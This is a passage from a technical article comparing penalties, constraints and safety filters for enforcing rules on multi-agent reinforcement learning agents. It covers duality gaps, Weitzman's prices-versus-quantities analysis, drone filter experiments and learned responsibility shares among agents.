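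However, many other policies may be equally good under the same penalty. With a penalty of 8, the fourth car gains 8 by closing the gap and loses 8 to the penalty, so closing it always, never or half the time are all equally good. The designer wanted only the last of these. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the budget takes a risky action 10% of the time. The only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes every other frequency optimal, including 100%. They conclude that penalties alone are a poor way to enforce a limit that allows some risk.

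The result also doesn't guarantee that training will find a best policy. But Paternain and colleagues show that little is lost by using a neural network that can closely imitate any policy. If its action probabilities in any state differ from the ideal ones by at most $\epsilon$ in total, the pattern of visited states and actions differs by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this bound is $100\epsilon$, so small errors can add up for an agent that looks far ahead.

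### Two agents with separate coins

With several agents, the gap can be positive even if they all want the same thing. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show this in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using an example with two agents, two actions and a single state. Suppose two vans each go north or south at every step. They can do a job only when they are in the same district, and each completed job earns 1. The discount factor is ½, so vans that always meet earn 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Each district must receive jobs worth at least ⅛.

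If the vans can toss one coin together, they go north together one time in 16 and south together otherwise. Both districts get enough, and the vans never miss each other. If each van tosses its own coin, they sometimes end up apart. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that each van goes north. The problem is then

$$\max_{p,q}\ 2pq + 2(1-p)(1-q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2pq \ge \tfrac18, \quad 2(1-p)(1-q) \ge \tfrac18.$$

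One of the two best solutions is $p = q = ¼$, and the other swaps north and south.

| How the vans choose | Both north | Both south | Apart | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared coin | 1/16 | 15/16 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate coins | 1/16 | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1.25 |

A multiplier method would pay a bonus for jobs in each district. With bonuses $\lambda_N$ and $\lambda_S$, the best value of the priced problem is

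$$2 + 2\max(\lambda_N, \lambda_S) - \tfrac18(\lambda_N + \lambda_S),$$

which is lowest when both bonuses are zero, and is then 2. The best that separate coins can achieve is 1.25, so the gap is 0.75.

No choice of bonuses makes the vans behave as the designer wants. Their compromise wastes six steps in 16, so it is always worse than sending both vans to whichever district has the higher bonus. For the fourth car at the merge, by contrast, closing the gap half the time was at least tied for best at the right penalty. When Chen and colleagues ran a multiplier method on the van example, the agents alternated between always choosing one action and always choosing the other. Each of these policies leaves one requirement completely unmet. For the general case, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining violations that shrinks with more training, but only down to a level set by the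 gap.

They also propose a method without multipliers. Each round, it improves one requirement that the agents currently fail, or the reward if they meet every requirement. On the vans' problem, this came close to the best solution for separate coins, and the agents met both requirements from about round 2,500 on. The results were reversed in a second example. The multiplier method found the best policy in one round, while the method without multipliers never met the requirement from certain starting points, so a designer may need to try both.

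A shared clock is enough to close the gap in the vans' case. If both vans go north on the fourth step only, that job is worth ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, exactly the amount required in the north, and the total is 2. Chen and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state. The state never changes here, so these policies cannot treat the fourth step differently from any other.

### Why two other papers find no gap

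Khan and Subramanian's *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) states a theorem that seems to contradict this. A POMDP is a decision problem in which agents see only part of the state. According to the theorem, strong duality holds for cooperating agents, each of which may use everything it has seen and done so far. Their *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) repeats the theorem and builds a learning method on it.

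The ability to count steps from memory does not explain the difference, because a gap remains when the vans make only one trip and memory cannot help. Suppose they must meet in each district with probability at least 1/16. With separate coins, they can meet with probability at most 10/16, while the priced problem again gives 1, a gap of 3/8. This one-trip problem satisfies the theorem's stated conditions, including Slater's.

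The important difference is whether the agents can randomize jointly. Both papers specify that each agent randomizes independently, with no common source of chance, but the proof requires the average of two joint strategies to be available as a strategy too. For example, the average of "both go north" and "both go south" keeps the vans together while randomizing their direction, which they cannot do with separate coins. The proof therefore works for agents that share a coin, but not for the independent agents in the theorem. A later talk on the same kind of model is listed in the seminar series CNI (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. Its abstract distinguishes decentralized policies from mixtures of them and describes a result for agents that "mix jointly".

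The designer should therefore give agents that have to randomize a common random number or some other shared signal, such as a traffic light for cars at a junction. If the agents cannot communicate while running, the designer can store the same list of random numbers in each of them beforehand.

Khan and Subramanian also point out that even the right multipliers may lead to a policy that breaks the constraints, for the same reason as with the fourth car. They consider this fairly harmless during learning, because the multipliers keep changing in response to violations. It matters more when the designer stops training and has to choose one policy to install.

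### Self-interested agents and a shared limit

With self-interested agents, the designer has to compare equilibria. Under a shared rule, each agent's allowed actions depend on what the others do, and an equilibrium of such a game is a generalized Nash equilibrium. A penalty is exact if every equilibrium of the game with the penalty obeys the rule and is also an equilibrium of the game with the rule as a constraint.

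Suppose two heating controllers share a supply of 10 kilowatts, and each can draw up to 8. A kilowatt is worth 3 to the first controller and 2 to the second. Both incur a penalty of $\lambda$ for every kilowatt by which their combined draw exceeds the supply.

| Penalty per kilowatt | Equilibrium | Total drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both draw 8 | 16 |
| 2.5 | The first draws 8, the second 2 | 10 |
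| 4 | Any split that adds up to 10 | 10 |

A penalty of 2.5 does not deter the first controller, but the rule holds because the second gives way. Above 3, the equilibria are the same as under a hard limit. Neither encoding then determines how much each controller gets, so a separate rule is needed for sharing the burden.

The penalty is exact if, in every violation, some agent can reduce the excess by itself and lose less by doing so than it saves in penalty. That agent would gain from the change, so no violation can be an equilibrium. In an equilibrium without violations, no agent is penalised and none can gain from a permitted change, so the same behaviour is also an equilibrium under the constraint.

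The penalty must also rise steeply as soon as the limit is exceeded. Suppose the designer sets each controller's penalty to ten times the square of the excess, a common choice because it is smooth. The controllers then settle 0.1 kilowatts over the limit, because the penalty for a very small excess is almost zero. A larger multiple reduces the excess but never eliminates it.

Sometimes no single agent can repair a violation. Suppose an ambulance can get through only if two cars both pull over. Pulling over lowers a car's reward by 1, and each car loses $\lambda$ if the ambulance is stuck. If neither has moved, a car that pulls over alone loses 1 and still loses $\lambda$, so both cars staying put is an equilibrium however large $\lambda$ is. A constraint that requires both cars to pull over would get the ambulance through. Penalizing each car by more than 1 for its own failure to pull over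 would also work, but this again means splitting the shared rule into individual duties.

A similar problem arises in proving that an equilibrium exists when each agent has its own constraint that depends on the others' behaviour. *On characterization and existence of a constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) discusses an existence proof that needs a strong version of Slater's condition, in which each agent must be able to satisfy its constraint with some slack, whatever the others do. For cars, this would mean that each one could always avoid a collision by its own actions alone, which is often unrealistic. The paper describes constraints common to all agents as a possible way to avoid this requirement.

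### What multiplier methods achieve in games

Researchers have reached different conclusions about multipliers in potential games, where a single function measures how much any agent gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. Feng, Dorothy and Fu study such games with a constraint that depends on every agent's actions. They use a form of Slater's condition to ensure strong duality and propose a multiplier method that learns an approximate equilibrium. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues find that constrained potential games lack strong duality in general and call multiplier methods "potentially unsafe" for them.

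The van example shows that the usual Slater's condition is not enough by itself to close the gap when agents randomize independently. Two vans with the same reward form a simple potential game. If each goes north half the time, each district gets ½, four times what it needs, so the condition holds, but the gap is still 0.75. Before relying on a multiplier method, a designer should therefore check which version of the condition its proof uses and whether the agents can randomize jointly.

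Alatur and colleagues propose improving one agent at a time. With the others held fixed, each agent faces its own constrained problem, and the duality gap for a single agent is zero. Their method computes such an improvement for each agent and adopts the one that helps most. They prove that the method reaches an equilibrium and that the agents can explore safely while learning.

An equilibrium reached in this way need not be the best one. If one van goes north a sixth of the time and the other goes north three eighths of the time, the north gets exactly what it needs, and neither van can improve the result unless the other changes at the same time. The total value is about 1.17, compared with 1.25 when both go north a quarter of the time.

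Even a budget that the agents meet may guarantee less than it appears to. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) considers self-interested agents with a shared limit, such as buildings that each minimize their own energy bill while sharing a limit on voltage. The usual penalty is proportional to the distance from the limit and is negative below it, so time spent under the limit can offset time spent over it. If the voltage is one unit under the limit for nine steps and nine units over it on the tenth, the penalties sum to zero.

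| Quantity in the penalty | Average over ten steps | What a ceiling on it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance above the limit, negative when below | 0 | Only the average |
| 1 when over the limit, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | How often violations happen |
| Distance above the limit, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | How severe violations are |

With the usual penalty, the buildings' net penalty is zero. Tabas and colleagues show that the same algorithm gives a more useful guarantee when used with either of the other quantities. In this example, a ceiling of 0.9 on the last quantity ensures that the worst tenth of steps are at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 units over the limit on average. With discounting, all of these guarantees mainly cover the near future, because later steps count for less.

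### A checklist for the designer

1. Penalize something that a program can observe at the moment it happens, such as too short a gap, rather than the accident it might cause.
2. Find the longest possible delay between a violation and its penalty, and calculate the threshold from it. If the delay has no limit, use a constraint.
3. If violations happen by chance, divide the gain from each tempting action by its probability of breaking the rule. The penalty has to exceed the largest result.
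4. For a cost budget, make sure that some policy stays strictly within it. Then measure violations under the policy that will actually run, since an average over training can hide a policy that always breaks the rule.
5. If several agents must randomize, give them a shared signal.
6. If the agents are self-interested, look for violations that none of them can repair alone, and give each agent its own duty with its own penalty.

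## Choosing the safer encoding

A penalty and a constraint can produce the same behaviour when the designer knows what each agent gains by breaking the rule. Usually the designer has to guess. A fixed penalty sets how much reward an agent loses per violation, so if the guess is wrong, agents may break the rule more or less often than the designer expected. A constraint sets the number of violations, but a wrong guess may mean that agents give up more or less reward than expected by obeying.

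Economists know this choice from pollution control, where a government can tax emissions or limit them. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman derived a formula for determining which works better when the government is unsure of the polluters' costs.

### Weitzman's formula

Suppose the rule concerns how many metres of room a car leaves for others. Each extra metre costs the car more than the last one and prevents less harm. The designer can order a certain number of metres, or charge a fixed price for every metre missing. The average advantage of the price over the order is then

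$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''} - \frac{\sigma^2 H''}{2C''^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(C'' - H'').$$

Here $C''$ is how steeply the cost of one more metre rises as the car leaves more room. $H''$ is how steeply the harm from one more missing metre rises as the gap shrinks. The designer's typical error about the cost of a metre is $\sigma$, a standard deviation. (Weitzman writes the formula with the curvature of the benefits of compliance, $B''$, which equals $-H''$.)

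The two terms describe what happens when the designer misjudges the car's costs. If a metre costs the car $\sigma$ more than expected, a car that faces a price leaves $\sigma/C''$ fewer metres. The first term comes from the compliance cost this saves the car. The second term arises because the gap now varies with the car's costs. If harm rises increasingly steeply as the gap shrinks, a smaller gap adds more harm than an equally likely larger gap prevents. Under an order the gap stays the same, so the car saves nothing and the harm does not vary.

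With $\sigma$ = 2, the formula gives these results.

| $C''$ (compliance cost) | $H''$ (harm) | Advantage of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | −4 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.125 |

Steeply rising harm favours a limit, because variation in the gap becomes dangerous. The case for a price is stronger when compliance costs rise steeply, because the car then changes its gap very little if the designer has misjudged its costs. For the same reason, the two methods then lead to nearly the same gap, so the advantage in the last row is small. The disadvantage of a price has no such bound, because when compliance costs are almost flat, a tiny error in the price can produce far too much compliance or almost none. Weitzman concludes that a price can be a disastrous choice far more often than a limit can. In one of his examples, a rescue operation needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines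 to supply them wastes some money, but offering a price per flight could bring too few.

The designer's uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it affects both methods equally on average. This changes if harm and the burden of compliance rise together. At rush hour, for example, drivers may gain the most from closing a gap when closing it does the most harm. A fixed penalty would then allow the most violations when they are most harmful, and Weitzman's fuller formula shifts towards limits.

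The number of agents matters too. If harm depends on what $n$ agents do in total, and the designer's errors about any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the second term of the formula shrinks by the factor

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

This holds the group's combined cost curve fixed. The two terms in the table's second row are 2 and 6. With four agents whose costs are unrelated, the 6 falls to 1.5 and the penalty is better by 0.5, because surprises in the agents' costs tend to offset each other. If all four agents are alike, $\rho$ is 1 and the limit is still better by 4. Cars that run the same software are probably close to the second case, since a designer who misjudges how one car responds to a penalty will misjudge the others in the same way.

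Weitzman (2019) finds in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that when several regulators set policy strategically and their uncertainties are independent, each still does best by comparing its own two slopes.

### Steep harm at the merge

In the merging example, each closure has done 5 units of harm so far. Suppose instead that the first does 5 and each further one does 50, because the merging car runs out of road. The designer believes the four cars gain 1, 3, 4 and 8 from closing the gap, and sets a penalty of 5. If those estimates are right, only the fourth car closes the gap and welfare is 3, as before.

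If the third car's gain is really 6, two cars close, gaining 14 and doing 55 units of harm, so welfare is −41. A constraint that forbids closing gives a welfare of 0 in both cases. Compared with the constraint, the penalty gains 3 without this error and loses 41 with it, so it is better on average only if the chance of the error is below 3/44, or about 7%.

A penalty of 7 would deter the third car and still let the fourth close. But it leaves less room for overestimating the fourth car's gain, because that car would stop closing if its gain turned out to be 6 instead of 8. The penalty also fails as badly as before if the third car's gain is above 7.

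### Mixed schemes

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's case for limits depends on a fixed tax rate. A limit is a kind of price schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount above it. They argue that a schedule that always charges exactly the harm done, like the Pigouvian tax described earlier, is better. Weitzman had set such schedules aside as too complicated to use in practice. That reason is weaker for training software, which can apply a schedule as easily as a single number.

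At the merge, the schedule would charge 5 for the first closure and 50 for each further one, so no car would knowingly be the second to close. But each car has to know what the others are doing. Kaplow and Shavell see the same difficulty with polluting firms, which learn the total only after the period ends, but they expect firms to predict it well after a few periods. Cars at a merge have only a second or two, so two may close at once, or the third may close before the fourth, which leaves welfare at 6 − 5 = 1 instead of 3.

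Kaplow and Shavell also describe tradable permits that solve this. Each permit carries a fee equal to the harm of the corresponding unit, so the first permit's fee equals the harm of the first unit. At the merge, the first permit would carry a fee of 5 and the second a fee of 50. The fourth car would pay up to 3 for the first permit and the third car only up to 1, so the fourth gets it. Nobody wants the second permit, and welfare is 3.

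Marc Roberts and Michael Spence are credited with showing in 1976 that a mixture of a fixed charge and a limit can do better than either alone. A simple mixture for the merge allows one closure, gives it to the car that bids the most, and charges that car 5. The table gives the welfare for three sets of gains.

| Rule | Gains 1, 3, 4, 8 | Gains 1, 3, 6, 8 | Gains 1, 3, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
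| Penalty of 5 | 3 | −41 | 0 |
| At most one closure | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| At most one closure, with a penalty of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The limit prevents the second closure, which would be very harmful, and the penalty prevents a first closure whose harm would outweigh its benefit. However, the cars need some way to bid, and without one the results are likely to be worse than the last row shows.

### Where trained agents differ from polluters

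Producers in Weitzman's model always choose the most profitable amount. A trained agent only approximates its best behaviour, so it may break a rule even when the penalty is larger than the gain. This is another reason to prefer a constraint when a single violation would do great harm.

Two other differences make mistakes easier to correct. Weitzman says his comparison is irrelevant if planners can adjust their instruments continually and producers respond at once. A designer with a simulator is close to that position, because retraining with a new penalty harms nobody. So the formula matters mainly for errors that are discovered only on the road. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a regulator who sets a limit never learns what it costs firms to obey, because every firm obeys. But a software filter can record each action it blocks, so its designer can see how often and where the agents would have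 broken the rule.

A cost budget is harder to place in this comparison, because it looks like a limit but a multiplier enforces it through a price.

### Why an average is weaker than safety at every step

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses the usual formulation, in which the budget is a ceiling on the expected total of discounted costs. Discounting alone can make a disaster count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, to the total, so a car that crashed at step 500 of every trip would stay within a budget of 0.01.

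With several agents, a budget can also miss violations that happen together. Suppose each of the four cars closes the gap in 1% of merges, and harm is again 5 for the first closure and 50 for each further one.

| | Each car closes independently | All four close together |
|---|---|---|
| Average closures per merge | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Merges with more than one closure | 0.06% | 1% |
| Average harm per merge | 0.23 | 1.55 |

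Both groups use the same amount of a budget on closures, but the second does nearly seven times as much harm. A budget on harm would distinguish the two groups, but it would still allow an occasional merge in which all four cars close.

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, require safety in every state the agents visit. This is impossible from some states, such as when a car can no longer stop in time, so their method gives each agent two policies. The first aims only at safety, and the agents use it to find the states from which they can stay safe together. The second pursues the task but chooses only actions that keep the group within those states. If the group is outside them, the agents give up the task and try to keep the violation as small as possible.

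The agents update their policies one at a time, which avoids comparing every combination of their actions. Li and Azizan prove that the process reaches an equilibrium in which no agent can improve the result by switching to other permitted actions on its own. The proof assumes that the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. It also covers only the exact procedure, not the neural-network approximation used for larger problems.

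Multiplier methods may also fail to meet their target average. Hazra and colleagues note that in practice these methods tend to oscillate and violate their constraints. Many other penalty methods take effect only after the agent has exceeded its limit. Hazra and colleagues propose a penalty function that gives a small reward below the limit and changes smoothly to a penalty above it. The reward levels off further below the limit, so the agent gains little from extreme caution. This may make training steadier, but it still enforces only an average.

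### Turning up the penalty

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much less work a group of agents gets done as the penalty for collisions rises. Up to ten simulated agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks without overlapping. For each pair of agents, a neural network learned to forecast separately how much an action would help cover the landmarks and what collisions would follow. The program applied a penalty weight to combine the forecasts only when it chose an action, so the researchers could try many weights on the same trained model. The table gives the results for ten agents, with averages and standard deviations over two training runs.

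| Penalty weight | Colliding pairs per step | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.122 ± 0.018 | 27.1% ± 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 ± 0.014 | 24.7% ± 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.053 ± 0.011 | 21.8% ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.034 ± 0.004 | 12.2% ± 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 1.9% ± 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.016 ± 0.0002 | 0.5% ± 0.1 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 eliminated more than half of the collisions and reduced coverage by a fifth. Raising it from 1 to 10 eliminated most of the remaining collisions but also nearly all of the coverage. There was still about one collision every 64 steps. With three agents, there were slightly more collisions at the highest weight than at half that weight, although the difference is within the variation between runs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest that agents under a very heavy penalty dodge erratically and run into one another.

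Part of the coverage loss may come from the method. The collision forecast is calculated as if the agents will ignore collisions after the next step, which is badly wrong when the weight is high. Agents trained separately for each weight might lose less coverage. The absolute figures are also less reliable, because the paper's main text reports 70–82% coverage for three agents, while its full results never exceed 48%.

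The ten-agent results do not quite support Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' conclusion that their sweep beats every rival method at all team sizes. A standard multiplier method averaged 0.025 collisions per step and 12.6% coverage, making it safer than their model at a weight of 2, which had about the same coverage. But the multiplier method's coverage had a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points over only two runs, which means one run covered about 21% of the landmarks and the other about 4%. A designer therefore could not rely on a single training run.

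### Filters and penalties in the same experiment

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) combined a filter with different penalties. Its simulated drones had to fly through a series of waypoints while staying at least half a metre apart. The barrier filter relies on an exact model of how two drones move. It handles only two drones at a time, starting with the neighbour posing the most urgent threat, so a drone that swerves away from one neighbour may fly into another.

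The researchers trained nine versions of the drones' policy and tested all of them with the filter on, for 25 flights with each of four random seeds. One penalty penalizes a drone whenever the filter changes its action. Another penalizes it for approaching when at least two other drones are within a metre, before any of them is too close. The table covers six of the versions, in tests with three waypoints per drone. "Crowding" is how often a drone had several others within a metre.

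| Training | Waypoints reached, six drones | Crowding, six drones | Waypoints reached, three drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 ± 0.24 | 21.9% | 2.14 ± 0.53 |
| No filter, penalty for being too close | 2.06 ± 0.24 | 19.7% | 2.40 ± 0.47 |
| Filter, no penalty | 2.33 ± 0.20 | 16.9% | 2.78 ± 0.28 |
| Filter, penalty for being too close | 2.27 ± 0.21 | 17.0% | 2.42 ± 0.42 |
| Filter, penalty when the filter intervenes | 1.74 ± 0.27 | 6.9% | 2.20 ± 0.36 |
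| Filter, penalty for crowding | 2.42 ± 0.20 | 15.1% | 2.71 ± 0.24 |

No drone in any version broke the distance rule, except in flights that began with drones already too close. The filter therefore provided the safety, and the penalties affected only how well the drones flew. The crowding penalty gave the best result with six drones, but its lead over the filter alone was smaller than the spread. With three drones, the filter alone did slightly better.

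The crowding penalty helped more in a simulation of air taxis, which turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. In one scenario, eight air taxis merged into one corridor. In another, sixteen flew through the crossing of two corridors. The near-collision rate is the share of recorded moments when two aircraft were closer than the required separation.

| Training | Travel time, merging | Near-collisions, merging | Travel time, crossing | Near-collisions, crossing |
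|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter, penalty for crowding | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

When both methods used the filter, adding the penalty cut travel time by 27% at the merge and 15% at the crossing, and at least halved near-collisions. Some near-collisions remained because the filter's guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft. Choi and colleagues do not report the spread across the 25 flights per method, so small differences, such as 0.056% versus 0.058%, mean little.

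How well a filter works also depends on its design. In a test with eight drones in two lines, this filter again allowed no near-collisions. Drones were too close in 9.1% (± 2.7) of the recorded data with another method, which learned its safety function from experience, and in 8.8% (± 10.7) with a simpler barrier filter. Both of these methods had been almost perfect with four drones.

An older experiment, Huang and Ontañón's 2020 study of a simple strategy game, compared a penalty with a constraint more directly. Some agents trained with a mask that removed impossible commands, and others with a penalty for issuing them. The masked agents learned the task on maps of every size. The penalised agents learned it on the smallest map but fell behind on larger ones, where far more commands are impossible, and the heaviest penalty worked worst. One reason may be that agents without a mask came to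 avoid useful actions too, as Zabounidis and colleagues later found in Craftax. In both games an impossible command only wastes a turn, so these results are more about learning speed than safety.

### Adding or removing a filter after training

A designer may want to train with a filter and then remove it, for example to save computation in the car. This is risky, as the Craftax agents that failed without their mask show. If unsafe proposals never take effect, training does not discourage the agent from making them. Penalizing the agent whenever the filter intervenes does, as in the robot experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. But the drones reached about a quarter fewer waypoints with this penalty than with the filter alone. Choi and colleagues never switched the filter off in these tests, so it is unknown whether the drones' extra caution would have kept them apart without it.

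The opposite mistake is to train without a filter and add one at deployment. The filter then keeps interrupting the policy's proposed routes, and the agent ends up in situations it never encountered in training. Choi and colleagues tested this by flying three real drones through two shared waypoints. Drones trained with the full method finished in 12.95 seconds. When the policy had been trained without the filter, the flight took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from the others at the first waypoint, and it missed the waypoint and had to come round again. The flight was safe, but a car that repeatedly missed its exit would create other problems on the road.

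The mismatch mattered in simulations with three drones and no penalty, where training with the filter raised the number of waypoints reached from 2.14 to 2.78. The benefit was smaller in random layouts like those used for training, where the number rose from 1.62 to 1.75 out of two. In those layouts, the benefit almost disappeared when both policies had the crowding penalty. The policy trained without the filter reached 1.76 waypoints, and the one trained with it reached 1.78.

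Using the filter from the start of training is not ideal either, because it stops the agents from exploring. Drones trained that way reached 2.17 waypoints (± 0.47) in the three-drone test, compared with 2.78 (± 0.28) when Choi and colleagues left the filter off for the first half of training and then gradually raised the required distance from zero. That schedule works only in a simulator, since nothing prevents collisions during the first half.

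## Dividing the burden fairly among the agents

Agents can often obey a shared rule in several ways that differ in how much each agent gives up. In the earlier example of two heating controllers sharing 10 kilowatts, every split that added up to 10 was an equilibrium once the penalty was high enough. The designer needs another rule to choose among these splits, and "treat both the same" can mean several things.

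### Three kinds of equal treatment

Suppose one controller heats an office and the other a clinic, and each requests 8 kilowatts. Together they must cut 6 kilowatts. The office's loss from cutting $x$ kilowatts is $x^2/2$, and the clinic's is $x^2$, because its patients are more sensitive to cold.

| What is the same for both | Office cuts | Clinic cuts | Office's loss | Clinic's loss | Total loss |
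|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per kilowatt | 4 kW | 2 kW | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Limit of 5 kW | 3 kW | 3 kW | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Loss | 3.5 kW | 2.5 kW | 6.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 |

Identical constraints burden agents unequally whenever some lose more than others by obeying. Under a limit of 5 kilowatts each, for example, the clinic loses twice as much as the office. Applying the same penalty to both buildings gives the lowest total loss, while making their losses equal raises the total slightly.

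### Choosing an equilibrium with responsibility shares

Rosen proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) that games with shared constraints have an equilibrium. There are usually many, but if the payoffs are suitably concave, the designer can narrow them to one, called a normalized equilibrium, by fixing the ratios between the agents' penalties for using up the shared limit.

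Cao and colleagues set these ratios with responsibility shares. Agent $i$ receives a share $\rho_i$ of the penalty, the shares add up to 1, and the agent trains on the reward

$$r_i - N\lambda\rho_i\,c,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $c$ is the shared cost and $\lambda$ is a multiplier common to all agents. With equal shares of $1/N$, every agent faces the ordinary penalty $\lambda$.

In the heating example, each controller cuts its draw until one more kilowatt would cost it as much as the penalty. The office's loss from one more kilowatt is $x$ and the clinic's is $2x$, so

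$$x_{\text{office}} = 2\lambda\rho_{\text{office}}, \qquad 2x_{\text{clinic}} = 2\lambda\rho_{\text{clinic}}.$$

Equal shares of the responsibility give the first row of the table. Shares of one third for the office and two thirds for the clinic give the second row, and shares of about 0.41 and 0.59 give the third. The multiplier settles at 4, 4.5 and about 4.2 respectively, so the total draw is 10 kilowatts each time.

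Cao and colleagues prove that this works more generally. Changing the shares moves the agents smoothly from one equilibrium to another, and every binding limit stays exactly at its budget, although welfare may change. The proof requires each agent's payoff to be concave in its own actions and the shared costs to be convex. Roughly speaking, each agent's incentives must also depend more on its own actions than on other agents'. Some joint behaviour must stay strictly within all the limits, and the same limits must bind as the shares change. Agents controlled by neural networks do not meet these conditions.

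Agents also need a way to reach the equilibrium. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, designed fairly decentralized algorithms for this, but the players still have to coordinate repeatedly because the constraints link them.

### When unequal shares raise welfare

Equal shares maximize welfare in the heating example because both controllers stop cutting at the point where cutting one more kilowatt would cause each the same loss. Moving part of the cut from one building to the other would increase the total loss. The same holds under the theorem's conditions whenever each agent's reward depends only on its own actions. A designer therefore doesn't need to set unequal shares just because some agents find it harder to obey, since a uniform penalty already leads those agents to give up less.

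Unequal shares can help if the designer cares more about some agents than others. If the clinic's losses count double, the office should have two thirds of the responsibility.

Shares that differ between resources can also help when one agent's actions affect another's reward. Cao and colleagues give an example in which two agents share two limited resources. Agent 1 benefits when agent 2 uses the first resource and suffers when agent 2 uses the second, while agent 2 has the opposite interests. Welfare is highest, at −0.375, when agent 1 has three quarters of the responsibility for the first resource and one quarter for the second. The best shares that are the same for both resources give a welfare of −0.5.

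A third reason is that training may not have brought the agents to equilibrium. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. If they share responsibility equally, both might learn to wait, which avoids a collision but delivers nothing. If the robot without the package has more responsibility, it yields and the other goes through.

### Learning the shares during training

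Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), developed by Cao and colleagues, adjusts the shares while the agents are learning. It makes several copies of the current agents, trains each copy for a few updates with the current shares, and measures the resulting welfare. It uses these trials to estimate which change in the shares would raise welfare. It then discards the copies, changes the shares slightly, and continues training the real agents. The multiplier responds only to the total cost.

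If $\phi$ stands for the numbers that determine the shares, and $W$ is welfare after $q$ trial updates, the estimated gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}[W] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{dW}{d\phi}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[W\sum_{t=0}^{q-1}s_t\right].$$

The first term covers the direct effect of the shares on what the agents learn from a given set of data. The second covers their indirect effect, since changing what the agents learn also changes how they behave and therefore what data they collect. The term $s_t$ measures how a change in the shares affects the probability of the data collected at update $t$. The trials need at least two updates to capture both effects, because the agents collect the first batch of data before the shares have influenced them.

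In the main experiment on heating and cooling, LiRA ran eight copies for two updates each, then gave the real agents ten updates. The agents kept the same shares in every situation, so a building could not, for example, take a larger share at peak hours.

LiRA maximizes the agents' total welfare, so it would give one agent almost all of the responsibility if that raised the total. A designer who wants to protect particular agents can give them more weight in the total, but in all four of the paper's tasks every agent had the same weight.

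### Results in four tasks

Cao and colleagues used four tasks to compare LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. In the first, three buildings kept their occupants comfortable under a common grid limit. In the second, 400 agents each managed the stock of one product, with two limits on rejected orders. In the third, seven agents harvested a common resource, and in the fourth, four cars drove with a shared limit on safety events. The table gives means and standard deviations over six training runs for driving and three for each of the other tasks.

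| Task | Measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| | Electricity above the grid cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| Stock | Welfare (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Rejections, first limit (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
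| | Rejections, second limit (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest | Welfare | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| | Shared cost | 68 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| Driving | Welfare | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

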